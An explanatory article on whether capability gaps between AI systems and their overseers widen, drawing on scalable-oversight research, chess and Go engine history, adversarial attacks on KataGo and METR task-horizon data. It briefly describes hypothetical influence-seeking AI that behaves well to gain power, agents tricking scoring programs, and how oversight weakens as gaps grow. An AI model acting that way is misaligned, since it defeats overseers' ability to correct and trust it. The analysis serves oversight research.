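# Do capability gaps between AI systems and their human overseers compound or stabilize?

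## What a capability gap is, and what it would mean for it to compound

People supervise AI systems by reading their answers, reviewing their code, approving or refusing their actions, and deciding what to reward in training. All of this assumes that the person can tell good work from bad. AI systems already outperform their supervisors at some tasks, and the assumption gets weaker as the systems improve. A capability gap is the difference, on a stated scale, between how well an AI system and its overseer can do a kind of task. The overseer is whoever has to judge, correct or stop the system.

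Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making a limited amount of human supervision go far enough in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. According to the 2026 paper, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production.

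### Putting the gap on a scale

Write *a* for the AI's ability at some kind of task and *h* for the overseer's, both on one logarithmic scale. The gap is

g = a − h.

On a logarithmic scale equal steps stand for equal ratios, so ten more points mean the same multiple wherever one starts. Chess ratings work this way. An Elo rating is a score computed from wins and losses, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected result. For the side that is *d* points behind, the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

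p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

At d = 400 the exponent is 1, so the weaker side's expected score is p = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%, and the stronger side's is about 91%. At d = 800 the weaker side's expected score is 1/101, or about 1%. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger side's expected score to the weaker side's by ten.

Few tasks have a rating as good as that. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a similar gap, between what AI systems can do and what people, institutions and technical safeguards can do to control them, but they don't assign numbers to it. They point out that nobody has calibrated a common scale for the two, and that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. The choice of scale also changes how big the gap looks and how fast it seems to grow. Other researchers avoid ratings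 and measure AI progress by the length of task an AI agent can finish, which has its own difficulties.

Suppose, though, that a usable scale exists and the gap starts at 100 points. It can then do four things (the numbers are invented):

| Pattern | Gap in years 0 to 4 | What happens to the yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 100, 110, 121, 133, 146 | It grows because the gap has grown |
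| Steady widening | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 | It stays the same |
| Stabilizing | 100, 110, 115, 118, 119 | It shrinks towards zero |
| Narrowing | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 | It is negative |

After four years the compounding gap is only six points wider than the steadily widening one. Real measurements are noisy, so a short series could hardly distinguish the two. A gap compounds if being wider makes it widen faster. Acceleration alone doesn't prove this, because a gap can also accelerate when AI companies spend more on computing each year, whatever the state of their overseers. To support a claim of compounding, one needs a mechanism by which the gap's size speeds up its growth.

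Whether a gap compounds also depends on the units used to measure it. Suppose an AI system does twice as much work per hour as its overseer, and both double their output every year. On a logarithmic scale the gap is stable, because the ratio is always two. In raw units the gap compounds, because the overseer produces 1, 2, 4 and 8 while the AI produces 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the difference doubles every year. Both descriptions are correct. A manager who has to read all the surplus output will care about the raw difference, while someone asking who would win a contest will care about the ratio.

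### Whose ability counts as the overseer's

The size of a capability gap depends on which overseer the AI system is compared with. The overseer might be a programmer who reads code without any tools. The same programmer is a better overseer with a set of automatic tests, and perhaps better still with an AI model that flags suspicious lines. A company with fifty such reviewers and a procedure for stopping a release is also an overseer. Each of these has a different *h*, so the same AI system can be far more capable than the programmer without tools and roughly level with the company.

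When an overseer has AI help, *h* depends partly on *a*, because better AI gives better help. Suppose, as an illustration not based on measurements, that the AI gains 10 points a year, and that an overseer who uses the AI, or tools built with it, to check work gains *s* points for each point the AI gains. The overseer then gains 10*s* points a year and the gap grows by 10(1 − *s*). If *s* = 0.6, the overseer gains 6 points a year and the gap widens by 4. If *s* = 1, the gap stays the same size, and if *s* is above 1, it narrows.

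For the gap to compound in this picture, *s* has to fall as *g* grows. If *s* is 0.6 when the gap is 100 points and falls by 0.005 for every point the gap adds, the gap widens by 4 points in the first year, 4.2 in the second and about 4.4 in the third. After ten years it is 150 points, compared with 140 if *s* had stayed constant. After about nineteen years *s* reaches zero. From then on the overseer gets nothing from AI progress, and the gap widens by the 10 points the AI gains each year, so it no longer compounds. Compounding can continue past that point only if the AI's yearly gains themselves grow, or if *s* turns negative, meaning that people lose ability as AI improves, for instance because they stop practising.

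*s* is harder to measure than to define. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the supply of AI labour as having no fixed limit and human oversight as having one, so the share of work people can verify falls towards zero over time. Using AI to check AI lowers the cost of checking, so more of the work gets checked. But a checker that shares the weaknesses of the AI that did the work will miss the same errors, and the quality of the work can then fall while the measured share of verified work holds steady. An estimate of *s* based on the amount of checking done would therefore be too high.

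### Why the size of the gap does not settle whether oversight works

An overseer's job is to judge the system's work, which can be much easier than producing it and seldom requires outperforming the system. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number takes an enormous amount of computation, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. An overseer may therefore be far worse than the system at finding factors and still judge its answer reliably.

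According to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on generative AI in university mathematics, checking work is easier than producing it only where a bounded check exists, meaning roughly a definite procedure that settles the matter. Ill-structured modelling, unfamiliar problems and research-level argument have no such procedure, so the checker needs the full competence of someone who could have done the work. AI is also most useful on these tasks. The paper cites studies in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material correlated only weakly with how much they had understood, so an overseer who lacks the competence to check the work may not notice.

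Closer observation does not help with that. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a person can watch every step of a more competent agent and still not know whether the agent is right. The overseer lacks a trustworthy sign of correctness, and much of scalable oversight consists of attempts to create one. In debate, for example, two AI models argue about an answer before a weaker judge. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) instead proposes changing what people review. Reviewers who cannot judge every change to a program can still judge the decisions and contracts that the changes must satisfy, since those are short, stable and far fewer, and machines can check each change against them. This approach works for faults that the contracts rule out, but it will miss any others.

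Some tasks also have a limit on how well anyone can do them. An overseer who plays noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, will never fall behind a machine. Chance and chaos can also set limits. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Arvind Narayanan (2026) gives the example of a precise weather forecast a year ahead, which no intelligence could make because the atmosphere is chaotic.

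Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a widening gap may stay within a safe margin for some time, while a gap that has stopped growing may already be too wide for adequate oversight. Oversight can remain inadequate even while the gap narrows. They would judge oversight by whether it works in practice. A human reviewer's approval is a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome.

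None of those conditions is a matter of relative ability, and they can get worse while *g* stays the same. A company might give an unchanged AI agent access to its payment system, or let it take ten times as many actions a day. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the amount of oversight a process needs minus the amount it gets. Expertise, staff and monitoring tools determine how much oversight an organisation could achieve, but it may do less out of negligence or to save money. How large the capability gap is, how fast it changes and whether oversight still succeeds at that gap are therefore separate questions, and evidence on one is often no evidence on the others.

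### Does oversight erode, or do overseers grow with their tools?

In a short essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the case for erosion. He begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. One can persuade a voter by trying many messages and keeping those that work, but helping the voter find out whether the candidate deserves the vote requires understanding what one is doing, because no quick measurement shows success. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so it speeds up the pursuit of measurable goals far more than that of other goals. People will try to harness it with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they really want, and the proxies will diverge from what they want. For example, a police force that optimises for few complaints may end up suppressing complaints.

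For a while people can notice such failures and repair the proxies. In this argument, as the systems grow more complex, the repair work itself becomes too difficult for human reasoning, and people have to hand it over to trial and error as well, which again needs a measurable target. The original problem then comes back one level up, where it is harder to see. This is a mechanism for compounding in the strict sense, because the correction depends on human judgement keeping up with the systems it corrects, and a wider gap makes that judgement weaker.

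Christiano also describes a more hostile version, in which training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour earns it. Weeding them out requires "some kind of epistemic advantage" over them, meaning that the overseer must know or understand more than they do. Once AI systems outthink people, the overseer has to be automated too, and if it is built with machine learning, its training could also push it to seek influence.

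The essay gives no data or rates, and it describes only what happens if developers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the discussion under the post, Christiano wrote that in the median outcome people solve this well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman objected that the intermediate cases are unstable. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and reverse much of the earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly all of their control. His objection implies that the share *s* is unlikely to settle at a middling value such as 0.6.

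Five months before that essay, Christiano had co-written *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a way to keep the overseer ahead, called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, passes these to several copies of the current AI model and combines the replies into an answer. The model then trains to predict the combined answer directly. That makes it a better assistant, so the person working with copies of it can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. However capable the model becomes, the person with several copies is "modestly smarter" than the model alone at every stage, so the model's training target keeps improving.

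Everything depends on the assumption, which Christiano and colleagues state openly, that a person can coordinate several copies of the model so that together they do better than one copy. The strongest point in its favour is that even a small improvement, such as ten copies doing 10% better than one, would be enough, since any improvement gives the model something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, without the internal politics of human organisations, which outperform individuals in many fields despite far greater difficulties. Nested oversight, in which each overseer vouches for a somewhat stronger system that then oversees the next, relies on a related hope.

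The experiments tested much less than this. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program split up the problems in place of a person. The method learned all five nearly as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. These results are good evidence that the training loop can be stable but, as the paper says, no evidence that people can split up real problems. At each level, answers to harder questions were also slightly less accurate than answers to the easier ones they depended on, because several subanswers had to be right at once.

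Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reach a similar expectation from the history of technology in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI comes out ahead. Modern people are vastly more capable than their distant ancestors, with almost the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI is one more tool. An advance in AI can therefore improve both sides of the comparison, as they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They also argue that in many fields error is largely unavoidable and trained people are already close to the best achievable performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams with simple tools at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest.

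The writer Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never claimed biology sets the limit, which they said depends on the available data and on training, both of which can improve. This answers the objection but makes the prediction harder to test, because humans may keep adding better tools.

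They argue that requiring a human to approve every AI decision either makes approval a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor. They have more confidence in audits, monitoring, limited permissions, reversible actions and automatic cut-offs, none of which requires the overseer to match the system at its task. They also do not treat the outcome as assured. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan described a race between people augmented by AI and AI acting alone, which people can win if they work at it. He also warned of a "dependence spiral", in which someone uses AI for a task they have not mastered and then loses what little skill they had.

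Narayanan and Kapoor allow one clear exception, chess, where speed of calculation decides the game and a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan classes chess as a task limited by computation, unlike writing or medical research, where other limits bind, and states the thesis that most tasks are not like chess. Chess also shows how measuring an aided overseer by results can mislead. A player who always plays the machine's move is exactly as strong as the machine, so by results the gap is zero and *s* is 1, even though nobody is checking the machine's moves. The share that matters for oversight is the part of each AI gain that makes the overseer better at telling when the AI is wrong.

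## Chess and Go: the longest record of people facing stronger machines

Chess players have faced stronger machines for longer than almost anyone else. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In 2006, a commercial program, Deep Fritz, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2, and no major match of that kind has followed. Magnus Carlsen, who holds the highest human rating on record, sees "no chance" of beating a strong program, according to Onmanorama's *Magnus Carlsen on beating strong chess engines* (2025). In Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, people stayed ahead until 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

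### How far ahead the engines are

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) tracks the rating of the best chess program that players could buy or download in each year from 1985 to 2021, using Swedish Computer Chess Association ratings. The top rating reached 2712 in 2002 and 2872 in 2006. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives a best rating of 3558 for July 2020. By May 2026 the free program Stockfish was rated 3792 on the CCRL list (2026), which draws on almost two million games between 2,782 programs. The highest human rating has hardly risen in that time. Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives Kasparov's peak as 2851 and Carlsen's, from May 2014, as 2882.

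| Date | Best engine | Highest rating any person had reached | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2712 | 2851 | −139 |
| 2006 | 2872 | 2851 | 21 |
| July 2020 | 3558 | 2882 | 676 |
| May 2026 | 3792 | 2882 | 910 |

At face value, the gap between human and engine ratings grew by about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020 and by about 40 a year after that. This would mean it widened fairly steadily, with no sign of compounding. But the figures come from different lists, and the two kinds of rating do not share a scale.

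An Elo rating compares players who have met each other or have opponents in common. Engine ratings are based only on games between computers, according to ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*. Adding 200 points to every engine on such a list would leave its predictions about engine games unchanged, so the list alone cannot place engines above or below people. That requires games between engines and people, and Regan counts no more than a few hundred under tournament conditions in forty years, with at most a dozen for any one version of a machine. The Swedish association instead adjusted its scale by hand. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it lowered the whole list by about 70 points in 1989 and by another 100 in 2000 because the top engines looked too strong compared with people. The pace of play also differs, since the 2026 figure comes from blitz games, with two minutes a side and an extra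 second per move, while the human records come from slow games.

Regan tried to get round this by rating the moves themselves. He used a strong engine to evaluate every move in the famous matches, then worked out which human rating usually goes with errors of that size. He rated Deep Blue's play in 1997 at 2850, give or take 190 points, and Kasparov's at 2585, give or take 260, so the ranges overlap. The method also loses precision somewhere above 3000, so it cannot measure today's gap either. The direction is beyond doubt, but a figure such as 910 is only rough.

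Limits on hardware would not have closed the gap between people and chess engines. Regan describes a 2014 experiment in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on a machine fifty times faster. The chess news site Chessdom reports engines of only 4,096 bytes that play at a rating above 3100.

### Whether people improved along with the engines

Human ratings are relative too. If everybody improves by the same amount, nobody's rating changes, so flat human ratings might hide real progress. Bilalić and colleagues looked for such progress in more than 11.6 million moves from slow tournament games. They followed each year's twenty highest-rated players, the twenty best under 20, and the twenty best over 65. They used Stockfish to grade each move, leaving out the first ten moves of every game because top players tend to know them by heart.

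The best players improved only slightly from about the mid-1990s to the early 2010s. Between 1995 and 2010, their share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by around 2%, whereas an earlier study of world champions had found a rise of more than 8%. Juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when home computers, the internet and engines strong enough to learn from had all become available. The accuracy of the top twenty players also rose with the rating of the best engine (a correlation of 0.75), but this is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, since any two things that rise over four decades will correlate.

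Engines that use neural networks spread after 2017, and top players studied them eagerly. Carlsen called AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, his hero. Yet top players' accuracy did not rise, and in 2020 and 2021 it fell. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the older engines were already so far ahead that players could learn little more from a slightly better one. Accuracy also had little room to rise on the researchers' scale, since some top players had averaged 97% over a year.

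The overseer's gain for each point the AI gains (*s* in the previous section) was small while the engines were catching up with human players and close to zero afterwards. This fits the steadily widening gap in the table.

The transition was much more abrupt in Go. Before DeepMind's programs, the best Go software was rated about 2,000 and the best person near 4,000. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 and reports that no person has passed 3,900. The machines kept improving after they overtook people. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that the version of AlphaGo that beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017 lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of about 360 points.

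Professional Go players learned from these programs. In a 2023 PNAS paper, Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own choice, and rated a human move higher the less it fell short of the program's. Move quality and the number of new opening ideas both rose in the games from 2018 to 2021. A related study by Choi and colleagues, described by Bilalić and colleagues, found that move quality had been roughly flat until a free engine came out in early 2017. The gain exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players.

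A natural experiment supports the view that the programs caused this. Korean professionals doing military service had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their colleagues did.

Some of the gain may come from copying. Human moves have matched the programs' choices much more often since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises the possibility that players adopt machine solutions and pass them on. Memorising a program's moves helps players win, but it does not help them notice when the program is wrong.

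A better test of understanding would use positions that the player has never seen. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They first looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people might not have. The program's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had rejected, and searched for a direction in those numbers that separated the two. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if example positions could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped those that the patterns in human games explained as well as the patterns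 in AlphaZero's own games did.

Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles built on three or four of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two.

With four participants and no control group, the study is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. The grandmasters may have improved only because the later puzzles were easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves. Still, the result suggests that people can absorb some of a far stronger machine's knowledge when someone selects the lessons carefully. But a "correct" answer meant the move AlphaZero would play, so the experiment measured how well people could match its choices, not whether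 they could catch its mistakes.

### What a person adds to an engine

In 1998, Kasparov proposed another way of keeping up, a form of chess in which each player consults an engine and makes the final choice. Freestyle tournaments later admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the best-known one, in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines more than their chess. He also wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer that beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, was no match for a strong player with a laptop.

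These teams succeeded at a time when the best engines and the best people were, by the figures above, roughly level. A person who knew where engines went wrong could overrule them at the right moments, or run several and investigate where their moves differed. With a gap of several hundred points, such moments are rare.

In correspondence chess, the international federation allows players to use engines, and they have days for each move. Most games between leading players now end in draws, because an engine with that much time nearly always finds a defence. A stronger engine or a better human partner can therefore improve results only slightly.

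Regan argues that draws put a ceiling on ratings. Suppose an engine with rating *R* can draw a share *d* of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. The engine then scores at least *d*/2 per game. Under the Elo formula, its expected score falls as its opponent's rating lead grows, so that lead can't exceed the one at which the expected score equals *d*/2. If the engine can draw 10% of its games, the ceiling is about 510 points above *R*. At 50% it is about 190 points above, and at 90% about 35.

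Nobody knows *d* for play against a perfect opponent. On the CCRL list, 45.9% of games are draws, but that figure includes many games between engines of very different strength. Frederic Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the Elo ceiling near 4000, reasoning that chess is a draw with best play, but he does not derive the number.

The ceiling applies to games that start from a balanced position. To measure further progress, engine testers now start from lopsided openings and have each program play both sides, and some engines still do better than others. The ceiling also doesn't protect people who play without an engine. An amateur who can draw against almost anyone at correspondence speed with a good engine will lose every game without it.

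### How people came to beat superhuman Go programs

People can still beat superhuman Go programs, using a strategy that another program found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from the attacker's own moves. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

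An early attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

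Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. KataGo beats those same amateurs, so no single scale of strength can rank all three. A capability gap measured in rating points is an average over the positions that arise in ordinary games, so it can miss a kind of position that the weaker side understands better.

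One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the strategy without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested more thorough defences:

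- **More training on known attacks.** A version of KataGo from May 2024, which had trained on such positions for well over a year, lost 56% of its games to a new ring attack, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. An unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, beat the December 2023 version 91% of the time at a lower search setting.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds the defender beat every earlier attacker it had trained against. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move.
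- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a professional-level program on another network design, and it fell to ring attacks as well. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that meets only copies of itself may never see certain positions.

The defences made attacks less reliable at deep search, but none stopped newly trained attackers. This is odd because people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the ring.

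Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. Expertise and long familiarity were not enough to find it, which is worrying for overseers. More encouragingly, an automated search found it using relatively little compute, and people could then understand the result. The flaw was far easier to find than to repair, however. An overseer who knows about a system's weakness can refuse to rely on the system in those situations, but may wait years for a version without the weakness.

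### Human and AI together outside games

Most people who work with AI are more like the freestyle players than the Go attackers, because they see the machine's suggestion and make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the resulting 370 comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual results.

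The combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 but underperformed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, leaving the task to the stronger party would have produced better results.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments in the pool shows the difference clearly because it used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a person's value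 as a check on the AI falls as the gap widens, which would support the argument for erosion. But the experiments compared different tasks at one time and did not follow the same people as their AI improved.

The results might differ for newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters measured the AI alone, and the researchers' checks of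 the automated work were small. The loss has persisted with newer systems, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether it has grown.

Some combinations of people and AI do outperform both. In *AutoAnalysis*, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 2024 data and finds that the few studies that gave people feedback tended to show a gain over both. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help outperformed the better of the two alone by about 10%. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because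 people and models made different mistakes.

The early freestyle teams also succeeded because people and engines made different mistakes. This difference matters more to oversight than average scores do, since an overseer's main job is to stop the worst errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the worst errors that the AI misses, and the pooled averages do not show whether that happens.

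### What a board game can show about oversight

Games are a good place to measure how much people learn from a stronger machine, because the rules determine who won. Even someone who understands none of the moves can see the result, and millions of results make small changes visible. A person who supervises an AI system's research or medical advice may wait months for a comparable verdict, or never get one. The studies of human moves also relied on a still stronger engine to grade those moves. When the supervised system is itself the strongest available, no stronger system can grade its work.

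Chess engines are also unusually straightforward advisers because their developers train them to win games. A person who asks one for the best move has little reason to suspect that it is withholding a better one. The records of chess and Go therefore contain almost no evidence about advisers that have learned to please or mislead the people who check them.

The Go attackers also had an advantage that an overseer may lack. They could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and losing a game did them no harm. A developer can do much the same with an AI agent before release by running copies in a test environment. After release, the agent may meet situations that the developer didn't test, and its first serious mistake may be irreversible.

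## How long a task AI agents can finish, 2019 to 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. It times them on a set of tasks, then looks for the task length at which an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) named this length the 50% time horizon. METR explained in a post of the same title (2025) that it chose this measure because agents often have the skill for each single step but struggle to string many steps together.

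### How METR computes a time horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians, reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate.

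To test an agent, METR connects a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and a working procedure. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff choose the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent six times on every task in the main set. They also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and rescore those.

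Every run ends in success or failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α is the agent's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the *t* at which log₂ *t* = α/β.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has α = 4 and β = 0.5. Its success rate is 50% when log₂ t = 8, so its horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. On a 64-minute task the right side is 4 − 3 = 1, which gives a success rate of 73%. A success rate of 80% requires a right side of about 1.39, which corresponds to a 37-minute task. An agent with a four-hour horizon may therefore succeed four times out of five only on tasks of about half an hour. Anyone who gives it four-hour tasks will get faulty work half the time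 and will have to work out which results are faulty.

In practice, failures cluster on particular tasks, which makes supervision somewhat easier. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who learned to recognise the first group could do most of the checking on the others.

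A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified. The people METR timed had no previous knowledge of the project, so they resemble new hires or freelancers more than experienced staff.

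### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

On METR's original suite, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The pace then picked up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its most recent figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Those figures put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's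 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Individual horizons are much less certain than the table makes them look. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the suite has few very long tasks and the best agents can now do most of them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When an agent fails at almost nothing, its limit is hard to estimate. The human times for long tasks are also unreliable. As of its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By May it was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update has much longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates too.

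In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The November figure lies between the two forecasts.

### Tenfold a year, against a ruler that cannot move

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), while one that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold. If a supervisor can only ever properly review work that would take a person up to eight hours, an agent with a 40-hour horizon is at five times that limit. At the faster rate, its horizon would be 400 hours a year later, or fifty times the limit.

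On a logarithmic scale this gap widens steadily, by 3.3 doublings a year. That is about twice as fast as on the older trend, but the acceleration isn't by itself evidence of compounding, since it has other likely causes. AI companies have spent far more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its attempt succeeds, and AI now speeds up AI research.

The phrase "and that this never changes" is a weaker point in the inference. METR holds the human times in its measure constant, since they would be useless for measuring AI if they changed from year to year. The measure therefore can't show whether overseers are improving. It also doesn't show that agents have overtaken people at week-long tasks, because an agent at its horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR has usually recorded a task's length only when some professional completed it.

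It also matters whether the people METR timed had AI help. METR writes that they generally had the same instructions and "affordances" as the agents, but doesn't specify on that page whether these included AI models. If they worked without AI, a professional who uses it would need less time today, so the tasks would be shorter in AI-assisted hours. If AI help halved the human time for such tasks every year (an invented rate), the horizon would grow fivefold a year in AI-assisted hours, instead of tenfold.

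What human overseers can do with AI help is also likely to change somewhat. METR's *Progress Report* for December 2025 to February 2026 says that recent models speed up software developers, while those of early 2025 slowed experienced ones down. But producing work faster is a different skill from judging it, so even a good estimate of this speed-up would not show how long a task an overseer with AI help can judge.

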